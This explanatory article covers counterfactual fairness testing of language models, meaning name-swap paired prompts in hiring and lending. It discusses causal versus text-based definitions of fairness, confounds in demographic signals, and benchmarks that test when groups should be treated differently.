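# Counterfactual fairness tests for language models: whether fairness survives changed contexts, and what can be promised for unseen inputs

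## What a counterfactual fairness test is

A counterfactual fairness test checks whether a language model's answer about a person depends on a characteristic, such as race or gender, that should not affect it. The tester writes two prompts that differ only in the words that convey the characteristic, sends both to the model, and compares the answers. Researchers have run such tests on models that screen job applicants, assess loans and sort patients by urgency. The method comes from research on hiring.

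For example, a tester might ask a language model to act as a hiring manager for an entry-level analyst job and answer with one word, "yes" for a phone interview or "no" for none. The applicant's profile lists a degree, a grade average and two earlier jobs under the name Emily Walsh. The tester then sends the same text with only the name changed, to Lakisha Washington. If the model answers "yes" for Emily and "no" for Lakisha, the applicant's record can't explain the difference, because it was the same both times.

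Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 such pairs, using real American job postings and lists of distinctively White and distinctively Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 pairs. In 953, only the White name got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black name did. Of the thirteen later models, none significantly favoured White names, nine significantly favoured Black names, and four showed no clear preference.

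Race is the *protected attribute* here, the characteristic that should not affect the decision. The model receives only a *signal* of race, in this case a name, but a pronoun, a college or an accent can also be a signal. The two prompts form a *counterfactual pair*, and the *context* is everything they share, such as the instructions and the work history. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the decision changes. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it was 1,396 of 24,024, or 5.8 percent. The *fairness gap* is the signed difference between the two outputs, averaged over the pairs. For the same model, it was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. A model can have a high flip rate and a modest gap. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changed its answer on 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent, but most of those changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour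 of Black names.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) gives the strict standard, under which a model is fair with respect to an attribute if its output stays the same for every pair of inputs that differ only in that attribute. (In causal modelling, counterfactual fairness has a more demanding sense, which concerns how a decision would have come out had the person belonged to another group.) All fourteen models fail the strict standard, including the ones with no measurable gap. Almost any language model would fail it because of how these models produce text, even one with no sensitivity to names.

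### Why one prompt can give two answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the steps. From the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

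$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again. The number $T$ is the *temperature*. Low values concentrate the probability on the token with the highest score, and at zero the software always takes that token.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.6, and the chance of any other answer is negligible. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is about 0.60. If a tester sends the same prompt twice, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48. For an applicant whose probability of "yes" is 0.99, they will differ only about 2 percent of the time. So in a close case, a "yes" for Emily and a "no" for Lakisha is weak evidence that the name affected the answer. Testers can get better evidence by repeating each prompt many times,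 or by reading the probabilities directly if the provider discloses them.

Gao and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the noise, though perhaps not all. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, so the scores shift very slightly with the load. All thousand texts were identical for their first 102 tokens, which suggests that this effect is unlikely to change a one-word answer unless "yes" and "no" are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly reports that probabilities vary negligibly between runs when they are near 0 or 1, but significantly when they are between 0.2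 and 0.8. This makes testing harder, because these close cases are also the ones in which a name is most likely to change the decision.

A temperature of zero can also hide differences. If changing the name lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.60, the model still answers "yes" both times, so the test finds no difference.

### From employers to models

Economists developed this design to study employers. Surveys leave out much of what an employer sees, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look different to the person hiring. One remedy was to train matched pairs of actors, one White and one from a minority, and send them to real job interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list three problems with this method: training cannot make two people identical, the actors knew the purpose of the study and could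 adjust their behavior to fit it, and the expense kept the samples small.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Half, chosen at random, carried names that Massachusetts birth records showed to be distinctively White, and the other half carried distinctively African-American names. Résumés with White names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45 percent. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap of 3.2 percentage points had to come from the names. Experiments of this type, called correspondence studies, make up by far the largest share of field experiments on discrimination, according to the review *Field Experiments on Discrimination*.

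Strictly speaking, though, no employer in Boston or Chicago received a counterfactual pair. An employer who received the same résumé under two names might well have noticed, so each advertisement got up to four different résumés. The comparison therefore holds only on average across many employers. About 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Fifteen years later, in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) conceded that finding bias on average had not shown that any one firm was at fault.

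Testing a model avoids most of these obstacles. The tester can start a fresh session for each prompt, so the first résumé can't affect the response to the second, and every result concerns a single, identifiable decision-maker. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) recognized that this is legally valuable, because an investigator with access to a screening algorithm can find out how its decision on a given candidate would have differed if one feature had been different. Asking a human manager the same question is not useful, because the manager may lie or may not know. They were writing about algorithms trained to predict outcomes such as job performance, but their argument applies to language models with little change.

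Algorithms are also quicker to test than employers. Mullainathan recalls that the résumé study ran for months before it yielded a single data point, whereas a later study of a health-care algorithm amounted to asking it about patients "hundreds of thousands of times". For race alone, Gao and colleagues collected 48,048 answers from each model, about ten times the number of résumés sent out in Boston and Chicago.

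Tests of language models lack the realistic setting of the older design, in which the employers in 2001 were filling real vacancies and handled the résumés as they handled any others. A model under test gets a prompt written by the researcher, which may be very different from the prompt a company uses.

### Paired tests and group measures

Group fairness measures compare how a system treats groups of real people, without any substitution. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an impact ratio for each race and gender category, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most favoured category. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths" rule of thumb flags a ratio of 80 percent or lower.

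A system can pass a counterfactual test that changes applicants' names but fail a comparison of approval rates between groups, or the reverse. Suppose two systems each screen 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, all with names typical of their group. The first ignores names and approves anyone with five unbroken years of work. Sixty applicants in group A and 30 in group B have such a record, so the approval rates differ even though changing a name never changes a decision. The second system approves every strong applicant, rejects every weak one, and approves borderline applicants only if their names are typical of group A. Its pool has 40 strong and 10 borderline applicants in group A, and 50 strong and 20 borderline in group B. It therefore approves 50 applicants from each group, but changing a borderline applicant's name can change the decision.

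| System | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | Flip rate when names change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores names | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Uses names in borderline cases | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 15% |

The first system fails the four-fifths rule badly but passes the paired test. The second has equal approval rates only because group B happened to have more strong applicants, and changing the names reverses its decision for all 30 borderline applicants. American law distinguishes between disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another, and disparate treatment, where the decision uses the characteristic itself. A paired test mainly tests for disparate treatment.

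The health-care algorithm that Mullainathan studied resembles the first system. It selected patients for extra help and affected the care of roughly a hundred million people in the United States. It used medical spending to estimate how sick patients were, and because the country spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones, it rated the Black patients as lower risks. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* cites the case to show that an algorithm can produce a disparity without using race explicitly. Changing a patient's race label would not have changed its ratings. The researchers found the fault by comparing Black and White patients who were similarly sick. According to their study, as cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting the fault would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help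 from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran both a group comparison and a paired comparison on applications from 801 real candidates for teaching posts in Texas. For the group comparison, GPT-3.5 scored each applicant from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when the passing score was 5 and less often when it was 4, and there was almost no difference when it was 3. These results were hard to interpret because the estimates were imprecise and the ratios of pass rates could not show whether the model favoured a group or the group had better applicants. For the paired comparison, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Across eight models, the female versions scored moderately higher than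 the male ones, and the minority versions generally scored higher than the White ones.

They also warn that passing such a test is limited evidence of fairness. A system that removes names before scoring will pass any test that changes only names. But when they removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the group ratios barely changed, and the models could still infer race and gender from what was left.

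Parziale and colleagues argue that paired comparison suits language models better than group measures do, because a model's outputs vary too much with wording and context to give consistent group statistics. That seems too strong when the output is a score, as the Texas study shows. The argument is more persuasive for advice or other free text, which has no selection rate to compute.

### What a result leaves open

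A paired test shows whether the output changed along with the signal, on the prompts tried. What we can conclude from that depends on three further questions. The first is what a difference between two answers means. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared female and male versions of 2,484 résumés. One candidate, for example, appeared as both Mrs. Emily Walker and Mr. Ryan Allen. GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates averaged $899 more for the male versions, but the versions also differed in a few descriptive words, such as "understanding" for her and "technical" for him. When both versions used the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it made up roughly a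 third to three fifths of the gap.

A model's answers can change even after a *baseline edit*, which is a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage cases, and fixed their analysis plan in advance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of their 36 planned comparisons stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and that the choice between rating and ranking the applicants had effects similar in size to the demographic ones.

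A model that shows little bias in one context can show more in another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple hiring prompts on which four models showed very little bias. They kept the same method of pairing but added ordinary details to the surrounding text, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

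Testers cannot try every possible prompt, so they have to sample. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> sequences of twenty tokens, and a résumé has hundreds of tokens. Testers draw pairs from a *test distribution* and count the *violations*, meaning pairs whose outputs differ by more than the test allows, as judged by a stated detector. The *violation rate* is the probability that a pair drawn at random from a stated distribution is a violation. A random sample can support a *certificate*, which bounds that rate at a given level of confidence. A certificate guarantees nothing about any particular applicant. That would require a *worst-case bound*, a limit that holds for every input in a set. The prompts a model receives in use come from the *deployment distribution*, which may differ from the test distribution.

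## Changing a word and changing a person

Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" on a résumé changes one line of text. If the applicant had belonged to another racial group from birth, her schools, her employers and perhaps her years of work experience would probably be different too. Researchers call both comparisons "counterfactual fairness", but a model can pass one and fail the other.

### The causal definition

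The term comes from *Counterfactual Fairness*, in which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. They had in mind ordinary statistical predictors, such as one that estimates how well an applicant will do in law school.

To work out what would have happened in that other world, they need a causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each observed fact about a person comes about. The protected attribute is $A$, and the other observed facts, such as grades or work history, are $X$. Behind them lie background factors $U$, which nothing else in the model causes and which nobody observes directly. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute $a$ and record $x$, every outcome $y$ and every alternative attribute $a'$,

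$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a, U) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a', U) = y \mid x, a]$$

Here $\hat{Y}(a', U)$ is the prediction the person would receive if the attribute were set to $a'$ and the background factors $U$ stayed the same. Both sides describe one person, whose actual attribute is $a$ and record is $x$, so the conditions after the bar are identical. The two sides differ only in the attribute fed into the equations.

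Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the person's background factors from the actual attribute and record.
2. Set the attribute to its other value, leaving the background factors alone.
3. Recompute everything that follows from the attribute, ending with the prediction.

Counterfactual fairness compares predictions for the same person with an attribute changed, which is stricter than comparing averages. If only the average prediction had to stay the same when everyone's attribute changed, a system could comply while treating half the population much worse and the other half much better.

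### The text version

Most machine-learning problems don't come with a causal model of people's lives. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did without one. They studied classifiers that flag toxic comments online, one of which rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. Their test takes a text $x$, swaps one identity word for another to get $x'$, and compares the classifier's two scores. The classifier passes if

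$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every text and every swap on a fixed list, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. There are no background factors to infer and nothing to recompute, since the rest of the text stays as it was.

Garg and colleagues describe this as a starting point, more limited than counterfactual fairness in general. Even within a text, changing an identity may require changing more than one word, as in their example of "Christians go to church" becoming "Jews go to temple".

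Tests of language models derive from the text version, though some cite the causal formula. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Kusner's equation to prompts. It combines some content $C$ with a demographic expression, once for each group, and requires the model's answers to both prompts to have much the same conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone, though their wording may vary. The paper treats $C$ as the counterpart of the observed record. But in Kusner's procedure the tester recomputes the record after changing the attribute, whereas $C$ stays fixed. The adapted formula resembles Kusner's but omits $U$.

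### One applicant, two tests

Suppose that $A = 1$ marks a group whose members lose a year of work to discrimination early in their careers, and $A = 0$ marks everyone else. Then

$$\text{experience} = U - A$$

where $U$ is the number of years a person would have worked without that loss. A hiring model computes its score as 2 × experience.

An applicant with $A = 1$ has five years of experience and scores 10. In the causal test, her background factor is $U = 5 + 1 = 6$, and setting $A$ to 0 while keeping $U$ at 6 gives her six years of experience and a score of 12. In the text test, the tester changes the word that conveys her group but leaves "five years" on the résumé, so the score stays at 10. The model passes the text test but fails the causal test by two points.

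Now suppose the company compensates for the lost year by using the score 2 × (experience + $A$). The applicant scores 2 × (5 + 1) = 12. In the causal test, she would have had six years of experience and no compensation, which also gives 12, so this model passes. In the text test, the résumé still lists five years but the compensation disappears, so her score drops to 10.

| Scoring rule | Actual applicant | Word changed | Person changed |
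|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × experience | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 × (experience + A) | 12 | 10 | 12 |

In this small world, the only sensible rule that passes both tests ignores experience. The score can't depend on $A$ if it is to pass the text test, so passing the causal test as well means it can't depend on anything $A$ has influenced. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for car insurance. In their example, one racial group prefers red cars but drives no more dangerously than anyone else, while aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars. Pricing by colour alone is unfair in the causal sense, but pricing by both colour and race can be fair, because the insurer can then subtract the influence of race on the choice of colour. Kusner and colleagues call it surprising that a fair predictor has to use the protected attribute, and a company that did so openly in hiring might well face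 a claim of disparate treatment.

They also tested the definition on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance-test scores. Dropping race and sex from the inputs, which is enough to pass a word-swap test, increased the typical error slightly, from 0.873 to 0.894. But when the researchers simulated the students with a different race, the predictions still shifted, though less than before, because race had influenced the grades and test scores. Predictors built from estimated background factors had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. Those predictors are fair only if the assumed causal model is right, and the simulation also used that type of model.

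The two tests are somewhat related. Kusner and colleagues allow a variant in which the analyst marks some causal paths from the attribute to the decision as unfair, and holds the facts that lie off those paths at their actual values. If the analyst marks only the direct path, in which the decision-maker reacts to the attribute itself, then the whole résumé stays fixed and the calculation comes close to a word swap. So a tester who swaps words effectively accepts every earlier influence of race or gender on the record. That may be reasonable for an employer who did not cause the lost year, but a tester can make this choice without noticing.

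### Whether a group statistic can replace the causal model

The causal test depends on equations that nobody can fully check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not identify the right one. A statistic computed from the decisions alone would be convenient if it could replace the equations.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are basically equivalent and offered a theorem for each direction. Demographic parity means that predictions have the same distribution in every group, so that, for example, approval rates are equal.

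The theorem that counterfactual fairness implies parity assumes that the background factors have the same distribution in every group. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, setting everyone in group $a$ to $a'$ leaves the distribution of their predictions unchanged. After the change, these people have the same attribute and the same distribution of background factors as group $a'$, so their predictions have the same distribution as that group's. The two groups' predictions therefore had the same distribution before the change. In the hiring example, the compensated score is always $2U$, so if $U$ has the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too.

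*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives the same implication for admissions at the University of California at Berkeley, assuming that no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. In the 1970s the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, and the usual textbook explanation is that women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Even if every department treats men and women identically, this pattern violates demographic parity and therefore Kusner's basic definition. The variant with marked paths exists partly for cases like this, since it lets an analyst treat the choice of department as acceptable.

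The theorem in the other direction caused the dispute. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the background factor. A new predictor then repeats that output, so changing the attribute does not change the prediction. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that this mistakes a mathematical construction for a fact about people, and gave a counterexample that fits the hiring case.

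Let experience have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of one year in both groups, around a mean of six years for $A = 0$ and five years for $A = 1$. The model scores applicants by how far they are above or below their own group's mean. Both groups then have exactly the same distribution of scores, so parity holds. Take a person with $A = 1$ and six years of experience, whose score is +1. The score she would have had with $A = 0$ depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the experience a person would have in one group and the experience the same person would have in the other:

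| Correlation ρ | Her score with A = 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | exactly +1 |
| 0.5 | centred on +0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87 |
| 0 | centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 |

The model is counterfactually fair only if $\rho = 1$, when everyone in the disadvantaged group loses exactly one year, rather than some people losing three years and others none. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from data, because each person belongs to only one group and all three rows of the table would produce identical records.

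Silva's argument is stronger, because calling a number a background factor doesn't make it one. But the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity is not enough once someone has specified the causal model. They claim only that an analyst who is free to choose the model can always find one under which parity is enough. That is a good reason not to let a company choose the model when defending its own software.

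Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that which group statistic matches counterfactual fairness, if any, depends on how the data arose. An analyst therefore has to know this to choose the right one. If the data contain measurement error, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. If cases were selected by their outcomes, it is equivalent to equalized odds (equal error rates across groups). If they were selected by their other features, it is equivalent to calibration (a given score predicts the same outcome rate in each group).

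None of these equivalences holds for the text test. The screening system described earlier ignored names, so it passed every name swap, yet it approved 60 applicants from one group and 30 from the other.

### Building both kinds of pair

If nobody can write down the equations, a language model might be able to approximate them. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, built pairs both ways from two sets of records, one on children who may have a urinary tract infection and the other on criminal defendants in Florida. They tested TabPFN, which uses the same type of neural network as a language model but makes predictions from tables.

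For the "flip" pairs, the researchers changed only the entry for race. For the other pairs, they gave each record to a small Llama model and asked what it would look like if the person's race had been different. They told the model to change only features with a plausible causal link to race and to avoid stereotypes. They then estimated a causal structure from the data and discarded any pair that conflicted with it. This removed 32% of the pairs for the children, leaving 271 of 398, and 23% for the defendants, leaving 2,853 of 3,696.

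The researchers used each set of pairs to compute a correction to TabPFN's internal activity and tried it on both sets of records. The results depended on which pairs they used. Corrections from the generated pairs reduced the measured effect of race in all four trials, by 0.018 to 0.088 on a probability scale. Those from the flip pairs reduced it by 0.089 to 0.154 in three trials and increased it by 0.165 in the fourth. Anderson and colleagues suspect that flipping one entry can create unrealistic records, but they note that the two sets also differed in size and filtering. The causal check is also weak because it assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. A generated pair is perhaps best regarded as one guess about how a person's record would differ if their race were different.

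### The objection that nobody can change race alone

American courts often think about discrimination in counterfactual terms. Phenomenal World (2019) recounts that Pearl supports his causal theory with the ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which asks whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and all else been equal. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this question makes no sense. The argument runs as follows:

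1. In the statistical theory behind such tests, a cause is a treatment, something one could apply to a person while that person otherwise stays the same.
2. Race is not a physical trait with effects of its own. Slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories, and those categories still shape schooling, housing and the way people interpret one another.
3. A person's race has therefore already influenced most of the facts that matter to an employer or a police officer, and changing it would change those facts too.
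4. So there is no otherwise identical person of another race, and no effect of race alone for a test to find.

A person's apparent race can be changed in practice. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up and went about New York as a white man. The difficulty, Kohler-Hausmann argues, is that make-up changes only a sign of race, and anyone who equates the sign with race has misunderstood what race is.

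Kusner and colleagues reject the step from premise 1 to the conclusion. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for a collection of more specific changes, each of which might be feasible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva dismisses a version of the objection as an "old favorite zombie". But the analyst still has to decide which changes belong in the collection. In the hiring example, changing race added one year of experience. If it had also meant a better school, the score might have been different again. Because the result of the causal test depends on which changes the analyst includes, the objection is a serious problem for that test.

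Marking some paths as fair doesn't remove the problem. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) explains that this kind of analysis assumes the influence of sex on the choice of department and its direct influence on admission are separate mechanisms, each of which could be changed without changing the other. The assumption fails if the choice of department is part of what sex means in that society.

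Defenders of paired tests usually give up on changing the person and propose to study the decision-maker instead. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, whose argument Kohler-Hausmann sets out at length, define the treatment as the race that the decision-maker perceives. It occurs at one moment, when the applicant's file arrives, and everything that happened to the applicant earlier counts as fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among causal inference researchers, who commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

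According to Kohler-Hausmann, the defence has to assume that one decision-maker's result doesn't depend on what other decision-makers saw. This is easy to arrange with a language model by starting a new session for each prompt. The defence must also assume that how the decision-maker learns the applicant's race makes no difference. This is much less certain for a model, which may react differently to a name, a pronoun and an explicit statement. The tester also controls only the signal and doesn't observe what the model infers from it.

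Her main reply is that the same problem arises within the employer's decision. Segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may take the same high-school diploma to mean less on a Black applicant's résumé. Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audits provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they do so because most people already agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the design has isolated race.

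Garg and colleagues point out that they alter words in a text, not anyone's identity, so the change they make is well defined. If a language model's answer differs reliably when only the name differs, we can still conclude that the name affected the answer, whether directly or by changing how the model interpreted the diploma. Calling that result "the effect of race" claims more than the test can support.

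### What else a name or an accent conveys

A name also signals more than race. It can suggest a person's age, since names go in and out of fashion, or religion, as Muhammad and Moshe do. It can also hint at the parents' income and education. A model may have learned any of these associations from its training text. When a tester replaces Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington, the measured gap reflects the combined effect of everything the names suggest.

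Some invented scores show how misleading this can be. Suppose a model rates the same résumé under four kinds of name:

| | Name typical of well-off families | Name typical of poor families |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Black name | 6.9 | 6.3 |

A tester who happens to compare White names from well-off families with Black names from poor ones will find a gap of 0.7 points, of which only 0.1 is associated with race and 0.6 with class. Using more names per group doesn't help if the lists still differ in class. The tester has to choose names that match on the other associations, or vary those associations separately, as in the table. Neither method is complete, because both depend on measuring what each name suggests to people, and people's associations may not match the model's.

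Kohler-Hausmann would add that unequal wealth is part of what race means in the United States, so class is not simply a contaminant here. Whether to remove it depends on the question. An employer checking whether the software disadvantages people called Lakisha needs the full gap of 0.7, but a researcher trying to explain that gap needs the breakdown.

Other signals vary in what else they convey. A pronoun conveys little besides gender, while a college affiliation is also a credential. An explicit statement, such as "the applicant is a Black woman", leaves the least doubt about the attribute, but few résumés contain one, and its presence may suggest that the writer thinks race is relevant. A swap can also change other wording, as in the salary experiment, where different descriptive words accompanied the female and male names.

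Accents raise the same problem in speech. A tester can ask several people to read the same script aloud, but an accent may convey region, class and first language along with ethnicity, and the speakers will also differ in pitch, pace and recording quality. Having one speaker perform several accents removes some of those differences, but the accents may sound like imitations. If software transcribes the recording before the language model receives it, the software may make more errors with some accents than with others. The model then gets different words for different speakers, so the tester needs to compare the transcripts before drawing any conclusion from the answers.

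## When the two answers ought to be the same

A gap between two answers is unfair only if the answers should have matched. No paired test can establish that, even one whose signal conveys only race. The tester has to decide this when choosing the pairs, and the right decision varies by request.

### Five requests

A loan application is the easiest case. If two applicants have the same income, debts and repayment history, their race or sex should not affect the decision, and American lenders generally may not consider either. The same rule looks odd in some other settings. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that DiscrimEval, a popular set of yes-or-no decisions for testing models, applies it to both loans and dating, as if people should be equally willing to date someone of any gender or age.

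A woman and a man of 50 who ask which cancer screening tests they need should get different lists, since most men have no cervix and most women have no prostate. If they ask how to prepare for a colonoscopy, the answers should match. Race is harder to judge, partly because medical opinion about it changes. Some formulas for estimating kidney function adjust the result for Black patients, while the newer, recommended ones do not. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), physicians and health equity specialists reviewed answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. When the model recommended the older formulas, most reviewers reported no bias.

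Suppose a job applicant asks whether a clothing store that forbids headwear can make her remove her hijab. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so she should get a different answer from someone who asks about a baseball cap. But the difference should come from the garment she mentions, not her name, because a model that assumed a woman called Fatima wore a hijab would be stereotyping her.

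Wang and colleagues also use the joke "What do Africans do to buy food? Take loans." If "Europeans" replaces "Africans", the joke keeps its form but no longer plays on a stereotype of poverty. A model that helps moderate a website could reasonably rate the original as more harmful.

In a salary negotiation, the right answer depends on what the person asks. Suppose employers in a field offer men $100,000 and equally qualified women $94,000. If a woman asks what offer to expect, $94,000 is accurate. If she asks how much to request, giving her a lower figure than a man would get helps preserve the gap. Wang and colleagues call questions about how the world is *descriptive* and questions about how it should be *normative*. They put prompts that could mean either in a separate class, *correlation*. A bare request for a salary estimate belongs in that class. The $899 gap that Keita and colleagues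 measured could therefore reflect either a forecast of unequal pay or a lower valuation of the women. In both cases, a recruiter who based offers on those estimates would pay women less.

### Swaps that change the meaning

In their work on toxic comments, Garg and colleagues call a pair of sentences an *asymmetric counterfactual* when swapping the identity word may change the correct output. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a classifier that must score them equally will either let the insult through or flag a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues would require equal scores only for symmetric pairs and remove the others from the set of swaps.

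They had no reliable way to find the others, because the size and direction of an asymmetry depend on the task and on the sensitivities of the people it serves. As a rule of thumb, they concentrated on comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic, because most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, whereas most swaps remove the toxicity of a comment that is toxic only because it attacks a particular group. The rule fails for "black power", which a swap turns into "white power".

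Garg and colleagues ignored the asymmetry when they trained a classifier to give a comment and its swapped version nearly equal scores. The new classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterparts, so equal scores were the wrong goal for about a third of the new misses. The new classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterparts. A standard measure of overall accuracy barely changed, so a tester who relied on it would not have noticed the additional misses.

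### Questions that call for a difference

Wang and colleagues report that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models treat any difference between groups as a fault. They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test for *difference awareness*, the ability to recognize when groups differ in a way that matters. In each set, the correct answer to half the questions is one of two groups, and the correct answer to the other half is that the groups are alike.

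| Subject | Type | Basis for the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Religion by country | Descriptive | Population figures from the Pew Research Center |
| Share of each group in an occupation | Descriptive | American labour statistics |
| Lawful different treatment | Descriptive | 66 scenarios that a legally trained author drew from case law |
| Grounds for asylum | Descriptive | Data on how governments treat religious minorities |
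| Harmful assumptions | Normative | An assumption does more harm if it fits a stereotype |
| Offensive statements | Normative | A statement does more harm if it reinforces a stereotype of a marginalized group |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Employers should correct for past discrimination |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Members of a dominant culture should not profit from a subordinated one at its expense |

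Two scores summarize the results for each set. Let $A$ be the number of times the model picks the right group when the groups differ, and $W$ the number of times it picks a group when it should have treated them alike. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A model that rarely differentiates, with $A = 100$ and $W = 10$, has a DiffAware of 0.10 and a CtxtAware of 0.91. A model that almost always differentiates, with $A = 900$ and $W = 900$, scores 0.90 and 0.50. A good model must score high on both.

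Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on the older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, sometimes by turning a correct factual answer into a wrong one. For example, a model's correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation would change to an answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay attention to group differences raised DiffAware on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

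The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four normative sets on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the questions that call for a difference, Luna correctly answered 17 percent of those about harmful assumptions and 77 percent of those about affirmative action. When the researchers had it answer again after each of three follow-up prompts, two of which told it to avoid bias, its average scores fell to 1 percent and 25 percent.

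Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They therefore had each model classify group membership as relevant or irrelevant before answering the question. This raised Luna's score on the affirmative-action questions that call for a difference from 77 to 90 percent. But Luna classified membership as relevant in 97 percent of the affirmative-action questions, when it was relevant in only half, and its overall accuracy fell from 60 to 52 percent. These figures imply that its accuracy on the questions that call for equal treatment fell from 44 to 14 percent. On cultural appropriation it erred the other way, classifying membership as relevant in only 11 percent of the questions. A tester therefore can't safely rely on the model to decide which pairs should match.

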